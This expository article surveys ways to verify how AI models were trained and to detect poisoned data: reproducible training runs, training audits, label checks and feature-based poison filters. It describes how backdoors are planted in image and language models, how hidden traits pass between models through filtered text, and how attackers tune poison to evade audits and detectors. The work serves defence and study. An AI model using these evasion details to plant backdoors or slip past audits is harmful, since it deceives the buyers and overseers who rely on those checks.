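At each training step, the program calculates a change to each weight from every example in a batch, then adds up the changes. Rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition, as it does when a model generates text. In training, many of the numbers also have opposite signs and cancel out, so a small change can disappear entirely. With three significant digits, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.4) gives 0, because −999.6 rounds to −1,000. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so even tiny differences can grow.

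*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of addition depends partly on how the developer splits the work among processors. Communication software then combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the number of processors and the network's layout. Some routines add each number as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between runs on the same machine. The software may also time several routines for the same calculation, each with its own order of addition, and pick the fastest.

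Using different types of chip causes further problems. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. The same seed produces different random numbers on different chips. Changing the number of machines usually changes the order in which the model reads the data.

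### Impossible, or just expensive?

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that, because of these differences, "a hash mismatch proves nothing" about a trained model. They would replace weight comparison with a signed statement that a particular training procedure ran under controlled conditions.

Hatta calls repeating training exactly difficult but not impossible, and makes it one of seven requirements for AI systems that outsiders can verify. Developers would have to list every input, including the exact dataset, and training on those inputs again would have to produce identical weights. Where scale makes this infeasible, developers would have to state how large a difference is acceptable and which statistical test they would use to judge it. Hatta concedes that requiring full repetition is unrealistic for models with a trillion weights, and suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders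 repeat only parts of the training.

The two positions are fairly close in practice. Cesarano and Monperrus also see promise in checking whether a rerun's results fall within the expected range. But they rule out comparing the weights themselves because they believe there is no single correct result to compare them with. Several experiments contradict that belief.

Repeating a training run exactly on one type of machine can add little to the training time. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes small medical models that had identical hashes after two training runs. Replacing one unpredictable routine added about 1% to the training time, compared with 20–30% for PyTorch's general setting for repeatable results. Exact repetition also works for large models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026),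 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

But an outsider may not have the same machines. OPEN-1B, a language model from the company Gensyn, is the main test of whether training can be repeated on different hardware. It has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA processors for about a month. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition, made all supported chips round in the same way, and derived the order of the data from a seed. They published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA or Apple graphics processor, or on an ordinary processor, and check the result against the published hash.

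The run had to restart several times, and the team used the repeated steps to confirm that the hashes matched. Training took about five times as long as with ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, the model trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. It scored 25.4 on average, compared with OLMo's 31.9.

The original run and the replays both depend on Gensyn's proprietary software for the arithmetic. As with the shared compiler in Thompson's attack, malicious code in that software could affect both in the same way, so the hashes would still match.

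CertiSum instead avoids rounding until a sum is complete, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. This would normally be very slow, but Rhyner and colleagues train with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that the processor's ordinary addition is often exact. CertiSum checks whether it is exact and uses a slower method where it can't confirm this. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, the weights stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA processors for 200 training steps.

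| Experiment | Model | What matched | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* | Small medical models | Two full runs on the same hardware | About 1% |
| OPEN-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion weights, 80,957 steps | Repeated steps, with software for replay on other types of chip | About 400% |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | Runs on AMD and NVIDIA processors, and with the work split differently | 12–77%, depending on the model and input size |

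Exact repetition is possible, as Hatta argues, but not for most models that exist today, as Cesarano and Monperrus argue. A mismatch is evidence only if the developer prepared for exact repetition before training. CertiSum's lower overhead is encouraging, though it was measured over a very short run of 200 steps.

### Checking the data without an exact repeat

Repeating a whole training run costs at least as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check that also tolerates rounding differences. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals, called checkpoints. The auditor then has three tests:

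1. **Check the seed.** The developer has to compute it from the hashes of all the training examples. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing even one example afterwards would give a completely different order that no longer fits the checkpoints.
2. **Test what the model remembers.** A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. The auditor can therefore test whether it trained on the stated data between two checkpoints.
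3. **Retrain suspicious stretches.** The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the stated data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

For the second test, the auditor computes this value for an example d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. For example, if the average error on unseen text is 3.0 and the error on d falls from 3.0 to 2.8, M rises from 0 to 0.2.

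Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights. Testing 1% of the examples would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. The memory test could detect when a developer had left out as little as 5% of the data between two checkpoints. It couldn't detect secret additions, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. But large additions changed the weights unusually much, so the auditor could see where to retrain.

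Choi and colleagues' method could miss a modest amount of data that a developer added in only a few places, and they acknowledge that it can't detect inserted backdoors. The developer must also show the auditor confidential data, and the auditor needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) deal with secret additions by recording every training step. For each step, their software stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one. It also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. If the developer trained on extra data between two recorded steps, the fingerprint after the first wouldn't match the one before the second.

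They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their largest test, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It almost always detected swapped, added and omitted data when the amounts were those that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' method didn't reliably detect additions.

The attacks in these tests were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to find. If a developer swapped in 250 poisoned documents, each in a different step, replaying a random 1% of the steps would include at least one poisoned step 92% of the time. The chance would fall to 1% if all 250 were in one step, but if Souly and colleagues are right, one step may not be enough to plant a backdoor.

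A bigger weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't copy, change or imitate it, which is a lot to assume about someone who controls the machine and has a reason to cheat.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this assumption, but they are still too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs almost a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights. In ZkAudit, a zero-knowledge design described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that a model came from a particular hidden dataset. The developer can then answer an auditor's questions about that dataset and prove that the answers are correct. An auditor could, for example, learn how often a suspected trigger phrase occurs without seeing the text.

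### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines statistics with partial reruns. A scientist announces the data and settings, trains a model, and commits to its checkpoints by publishing a Merkle root after each pass through the data. A second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model under the same plan, checks whether the sizes and directions of the weight changes look normal, and reruns ten randomly chosen stretches of 50 steps.

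In the main experiment, verifiers checked 1,620 runs of three types of very small model, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They rejected every run in which the scientist had secretly corrupted the labels (or the images, for a model without labels), even if this affected only 10% of the examples. They also rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. Verifiers detected the corruption mainly through the reruns. They couldn't use the statistics to tell a faked run from an honest one, because the forger had copied them from real training.

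Reruns can miss an attack that affects only a small part of the training. When a scientist faked the last 10% of a run, the verifier accepted it 31% to 47% of the time. If someone tampered with only one stretch, for example to plant a backdoor, the verifier would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of checking that stretch. These figures assume that the verifier is honest and that the scientist must commit to the whole run before finding out which stretches the verifier will check.

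Inexact reruns can also let cheating go undetected. For the image classifier, rounding differences were so large that one verifier had to accept a rerun whose weights differed from the committed weights by up to 84% of the distance the committed weights had moved. In another case, a partly faked stretch of training passed because its error was within the tolerance. Exact reruns would not need a tolerance.

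Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model once, mostly because of the reference model. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds. Training a reference version of a large model would usually be infeasible, but the reruns could work without one if the verifier had another way to set the tolerance.

### Poison in the declared data

SciCheck detected corrupted labels in experiments where the scientist secretly changed the labels and the verifier used the original ones, so their results differed. If the declared dataset had already contained the wrong labels, both would have trained on them and the rerun would have matched, so SciCheck would have missed the poisoning.

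The same is true of exact repetition. OPEN-1B's training data comes from four public collections, and two thirds of it is web pages from a collection called DCLM-Baseline. Donaghy and colleagues relied on the quality checks done by the collections' makers and added only three simple filters, such as removing empty documents. If an attacker had already got 250 poisoned pages into DCLM-Baseline, every auditor who repeated the training would use the same pages in the same order and get the same backdoored model. The models would match, so the check would pass despite the attack, as it would for software rebuilt from the xz release archive.

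Donaghy and colleagues are right that their audit can reveal a backdoor planted with undisclosed data. They go too far in saying that an auditor can also be certain which biases the model may have, because the auditor knows exactly which documents the model was trained on but not what it learned from them.

These methods are therefore most useful to people who get a finished model from someone else. A company that buys data and trains its own model could use them to detect that an employee had swapped some of the data just before training, but not that the seller had poisoned the data.

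Checkpoints could still help after someone discovers a backdoor and its trigger. OPEN-1B has a checkpoint for every 100 steps, about 810 in total. If the backdoor appeared suddenly, an investigator could test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. About ten tests would narrow the search to 100 steps, or roughly 0.1% of the training text. If the poison was spread over the whole run, the investigator would still have to search the rest of the text for similar documents.

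## Which backdoors would each check catch?

A check can catch tampering only if it relies on something the attacker hasn't touched. A hash check relies on the file as its maker released it, re-derivation on the raw material, and fresh labelling on the judgement of new annotators.

The table below shows whether each check would catch a dirty-label and a clean-label attack at each point of tampering. In each case, the attacker controls only that point and everyone else is honest. Re-derivation here means that an outsider gets the raw material from somewhere other than the seller, such as a public archive, and repeats the processing.

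| Point of tampering | Attack | Hash | Signed provenance | Re-derivation from an independent copy | Fresh labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dirty-label: a web page shows a stop sign with the caption "speed limit" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Source | Clean-label: someone puts stickers on real stop signs | No | No | No | No |
| Labelling | Dirty-label: an annotator marks stop signs with stickers as speed limits | No | No, but it names the annotator | No | Yes |
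| Labelling | Clean-label: an annotator gives users called Michael correct but old-fashioned answers | No | No, but it names the annotator | No | No |
| Processing | Dirty-label: a script moves some stop signs into a speed-limit folder | No | If the attacker can't forge the record | Yes | Yes |
| Processing | Clean-label: the colour converter adds a faint wave | No | If the attacker can't forge the record | Yes | No |
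| Release | Dirty-label: an intruder adds a mislabelled folder just before hashing | No | If the attacker can't forge the record | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Clean-label: an intruder swaps in photographs with a faint wave just before hashing | No | If the attacker can't forge the record | Yes | No |
| Delivery | Dirty-label: someone replaces the archive with a mislabelled one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
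| Delivery | Clean-label: someone replaces photographs with altered ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Fresh labelling can expose a wrong label wherever it came from, but only in the examples that someone relabels. It never exposes clean-label poison, which a new annotator would label the same way the original annotator did.

Re-derivation is most useful against a faint wave added during processing, since annotators would accept every photograph. It can detect the wave if the wave is stronger than the differences between honest conversions. When Yadav and Bottou rebuilt MNIST, no pixel was off by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) used a wave that changed pixels by up to 6 as a trigger, so a comparison as precise as the MNIST one would have revealed it.

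None of the four checks catches the stickers on real stop signs. An independent copy of the data doesn't help either, because it shows the same signs. It could help when the poison was at the source only briefly, as with a malicious Wikipedia edit timed for a snapshot. A copy made the following week might not contain that edit, but it would also differ by thousands of honest edits.

If the seller is the attacker, many of the successes in the table no longer hold, because the seller writes the records and may have the only copy of the raw material. Fresh labelling still works, because the buyer can arrange it without the seller's help.

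Ordinary accuracy tests add little protection against backdoors. In its table of defences, *Poisoned Acoustics* lists checking overall accuracy as catching neither changed labels nor a backdoor, and checking accuracy for each class as catching only changed labels.

### Relabelling one photograph in a hundred

Suppose a buyer has a million labelled photographs, including 250 stop signs that an attacker labelled "speed limit". The buyer pays for new labels on a random 1% of them, or 10,000 photographs. Suppose also that 3% of the original labels are honest mistakes and the new labels are always right. By the formula for spot checks, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned photograph is

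1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

On average, the sample contains only two or three poisoned examples, along with about 300 honest mistakes. The number of honest mistakes typically varies by about 17 between samples, so the total can't show whether there was an attack. Even relabelling the whole million would add only 250 disagreements to the 30,000 caused by honest mistakes. To notice them, the buyer would have to know the normal error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

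Someone who looks through the 300 disagreements might still notice that two of them are stop signs with the same yellow sticker, but would probably miss a fainter trigger. If the 250 photographs had correct labels, they would produce no extra disagreements, however many photographs the buyer relabelled.

The odds improve if the buyer knows who made each label. Suppose 100 annotators each labelled 10,000 photographs, and one of them made all 250 wrong labels.

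| Labels checked | Disagreements without an attack | Disagreements with the attack | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the whole dataset | 300 | 302 | 17 |
| 1% of the attacker's labels | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 10% of the attacker's labels | 30 | 54 | 5 |
| All of the attacker's labels | 300 | 542 | 17 |

Checking 10% of everyone's labels would probably expose the attacker, because an honest annotator with the same error rate would rarely reach 50 disagreements. This check would cost ten times as much as the original sample. The buyer could instead check 1% of everyone's labels and then look more closely at the annotators who did worst, but the attacker might not be among them.

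Real annotators also differ in skill, so a high count may only mean that an annotator is careless. And an intruder who can edit the label database could spread the 250 changes across all 100 annotators, two or three each. To catch this, the buyer would have to compare the database with records the annotators had signed themselves.

Comparing sellers' error rates works the same way, but only for small sellers. A seller who supplied 10,000 photographs would stand out as clearly as the annotator. For a seller who supplied half a million, the same 250 wrong labels would raise the error rate only from 3% to about 3.05%.

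### Searching images for poison

A buyer can also use a model to search for poison. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends checking labels to catch dirty-label attacks and examining a model's internal features to catch clean-label ones.

Two methods from 2018 began this line of work. Both train a model on the suspect data and compare the features it computes for the examples in each class. If some "speed limit" images share a trigger, their features should differ from those of the other "speed limit" images in a similar way. Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Mądry, finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious.

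Dey and Islam tested both methods, and a later refinement called SPECTRE, on an attack that changes only labels. The attacker picks 1,500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and gives them wrong labels that push the model towards a backdoor, although no training image contains the trigger. In one version, the trigger was a faint wave added to the image, and the model classified 99.7% of trucks with it as deer.

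| Method | Clean images lost to catch 90% of the poison, trucks to deer | The same, dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
| Dey and Islam's audit | 69 | 2,082 |

The older methods did badly because they examined a model that had already learned to fit the wrong labels. Dey and Islam instead took features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the dataset's labels. Their audit compares each image with the average of every class and flags it if another class fits better. To confirm that this was why the older methods failed, they also ran a simpler check, which compares each image's label with those of similar images. For dogs and cats, this check was barely better than guessing with the poisoned model's features, nearly perfect with those of an identical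 model trained on correct labels, and almost as good with DINOv2's.

The audit is essentially fresh labelling done by machine, and it is cheap enough that a buyer could run it on every example. Like fresh labelling, it misses clean-label images, because they fit the class they are labelled with.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that handles both kinds of poison and needs about 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, the method mixes the features of trusted images from the same class to match the suspect's features as closely as possible, then subtracts the mixture from the suspect's features. The remainder should be mostly random for a clean image. If many images in a class have similar remainders, they may share a trigger.

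Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the method caught 99.7% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the clean ones. It caught every image poisoned with Barni's faint wave or with an attack of the kind Turner and colleagues devised. It removed nothing from unpoisoned datasets. Each of the eight rival methods missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack.

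These are the best detection rates for clean-label images here, but the tests used a much higher share of poisoned images than 250 in a million. In every clean-label test, poisoned images made up at least a tenth of the targeted class. If a million photographs were divided evenly among 43 types of road sign, 250 poisoned ones in a single class would be about 1% of it. The method also assumes that the attacker targets only one class.

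Backdoors are harder to detect in finished models when less of the training data is poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that one test for backdoored models was right 95% of the time when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but only 54% of the time at 0.1%. Another test's accuracy fell from 100% to 72%.

### A proof that poison can be detected

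Most of these methods assume that poison looks a certain way, so an attacker can try to evade them by making poison that looks different. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such assumptions in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They proved that if poisoning works, the poisoned data must differ statistically from the clean data, and that a reasonably fast test can detect the difference, however much computing power the attacker has. An earlier method with a guarantee could take impractically long to run, and it assumed that poison produces the strongest features in a model.

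The proof guarantees only that the test will do better than guessing, so a test that was right 51% of the time would satisfy it. In experiments, the test did about as well as the best existing method. On the German road signs, it missed 1.2 percentage points more of the poison but raised slightly fewer false alarms.

The guarantee also requires that the data source was clean at some point. That may be a reasonable assumption for a dataset that grows over time, if the buyer trusts an early version. Someone buying a dataset for the first time has no trusted early version, and if the stickers were already on the signs when the first camera car recorded them, no clean version ever existed.

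### Searching text for poison

Filters for text have produced both very good and very bad results. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate how each question and answer would change the last layer of a language model during training. They then measure how evenly this change is spread over its 16 main directions:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

Here p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of the change in each direction. H is 0 if one direction has all of the change, and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. Zhao and colleagues found that H is usually higher for poisoned examples. They suggest this is because a poisoned example teaches the model both the normal task and the response to the trigger.

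The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. On unpoisoned datasets, it wrongly removed an average of 2.8% of the examples, with a range of 0.06% to 10.6%. But every attack ended the answer with an invitation to click a malicious link. Any careful reader would object to that, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter catches poisoned answers that look right.

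*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combines pictures and text. The filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 datasets, with 5.4% false alarms. Three other filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9%.

Other filters had the opposite result on data designed to attract buyers in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Training on this data improved a model's score on a standard test, so a buyer who judged the data by its benefits would have rated it highly. The training also planted a backdoor. One dataset labelled tweets about AI "negative" even if they weren't. Models trained on it became 17 to 21 percentage points more accurate on an untouched test set, but they also classified nearly all tweets about AI as negative.

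Wu and colleagues tested a filter that flags unnatural text. With false alarms capped at 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in two others, because the poisoned text was more fluent than the clean text. A filter that flags examples that are hard for the model to learn also failed, because the poisoned examples were easier to learn. Reversing the filters might help, as Wu and colleagues note, but a buyer wouldn't know in advance whether to reverse them.

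Fresh labelling would have worked better against this attack than either filter. A tenth of the tweets were poisoned, all with wrong labels, so relabelling 1,000 tweets at random would have found about 100 poisoned ones. Ordinary checks can easily catch an attacker who needs to poison this much of the data.

### Attackers who know the test

An attacker can often download the same detection software as the buyer and adjust the poison until it passes. Dey and Islam simulated this by letting the attacker choose which labels to change while staying below the audit's alarm level. In the dogs-to-cats attack, their audit found only 1.4% of the wrong labels. The simpler check, which counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, found 58.5% of them, although it had done worse than the audit against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade detection.

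Attacks adjusted to evade the audit succeeded less than about 30% of the time even without any defence, compared with 94.7% for the original attack, because the attacker had to give up the labels that were most useful for the backdoor. So the audit still had some value despite its low detection rate.

GradSentry did better in its own test. It caught all of the poison even when Zhao and colleagues padded the questions with harmless sentences and put half or more of the correct answer before the malicious link. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead search directly for wording with a low H, but they didn't test this.

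Even when such tests work, they also flag clean examples. A filter with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 20,000 clean examples in a dataset of a million, so even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one flagged example in 80 would be poisoned. A buyer can tolerate losing 2% of the data, but the flagged examples would be poor evidence against the seller.

### When only the record gives a warning

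Text written by a language model can carry a hidden trait that no filter finds. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a certain person, country or religion and to give short answers to 52,000 ordinary requests. They then removed every answer with any detectable hint of the trait. The remaining answers were harmless text, such as "59°" when asked to convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit.

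GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in about 80% of its replies to questions about its favourites after it was trained on answers from a model told to love him. A version trained on clean answers almost never named him. The usual form of subliminal learning requires two models with the same starting weights, but this trait passed from Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. They told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and which trait to look for. The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate as in clean data. A model trained on the data left after the judge's filtering still named Reagan 64% of the time. Having another model rewrite every answer only lowered this to 60%.

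A buyer could learn more from a signed record of which model wrote the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking the data's origin and testing the generating model for unwanted traits may still work when filters don't. The record also needs to include the model's instructions, because Draganov and colleagues used an ordinary public model, and a buyer who tested it without the instruction to love Reagan would have found nothing wrong. A dishonest seller could leave the instruction out of the record, though regenerating some of the answers might expose this.

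Checkers can also question the trained model directly. Draganov and colleagues did this with an AI judge, which flagged something odd in every test of the Reagan models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse on a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned.

This attack probably suits a dishonest seller better than an outsider. In most of the experiments, the whole dataset was poisoned, with half of it in the backdoored version. Success also depended on the share of poisoned answers, so 250 in a million would probably do nothing.

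Knowing the origin of the data can also help a buyer discover what the trait is. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) take several datasets that one model wrote for different tasks, train a copy of the same base model on each, and compare how the weights change. Changes that teach a skill vary a lot between tasks, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time.

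For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 2, 6 and 10 units in a direction related to programming, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one related to owls. The average change is 6 for programming and 1 for owls. The method divides each average by its variance, a measure of how much the three values differ. This gives about 0.6 for programming and 150 for owls, so the owl direction stands out. The researchers then exaggerate the change in that direction until the model starts mentioning owls in unrelated conversations.

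This method recovered hidden animal preferences even though the animal was not known in advance. It always finds some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to look at the result. It also works only if the buyer knows that the same model generated all the datasets, which a provenance record would show.

### Buying from several sellers

Data from several sellers can be more dangerous or less dangerous than data from one, depending on how the buyer uses it. Suppose each of five sellers has an independent 10% chance of supplying a poisoned dataset. If the buyer simply combines all five, the chance of including poison is

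1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, the clean data may not dilute the poison enough to stop it.

The buyer can instead have all five sellers label the same photographs and keep the label that most of them chose, so an attacker would have to corrupt three. The chance of three or more poisoned datasets is about 0.9%. The NSA's advice to accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites relies on the same idea.

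A vote between models might catch clean-label poison, which a vote on labels misses. The buyer trains a separate model on each seller's data and accepts the answer most of the models give. If one seller's photographs contain a trigger, only one of the five models should react to it. This could catch even stickers that were on the signs from the start, which none of the checks in the table can do. It requires five training runs, and each model learns from only a fifth of the data.

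Egan and colleagues describe a version for language models, by Narang and colleagues, that combines the answers of models trained on different datasets for the same task. The combined answers don't show a hidden trait when only a minority of the datasets carry it, but the models trained on those datasets still learn the trait.

All of this depends on the sellers being independent. If all five resell data from one supplier, the chance that most of the datasets are poisoned is 10% again, and when that happens the vote will favor the poisoned data. Shared origins are easy to miss because matching hashes reveal only exact copies. Ayrey came across about 18 copies of one chatbot dataset, and many sellers of text start from the same Common Crawl archive or use the same few language models.

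Even sellers who have never heard of each other can share a source. Two companies that film the same German streets will both record the same stickers on stop signs, so a buyer who wants independent pictures should get them from different towns.
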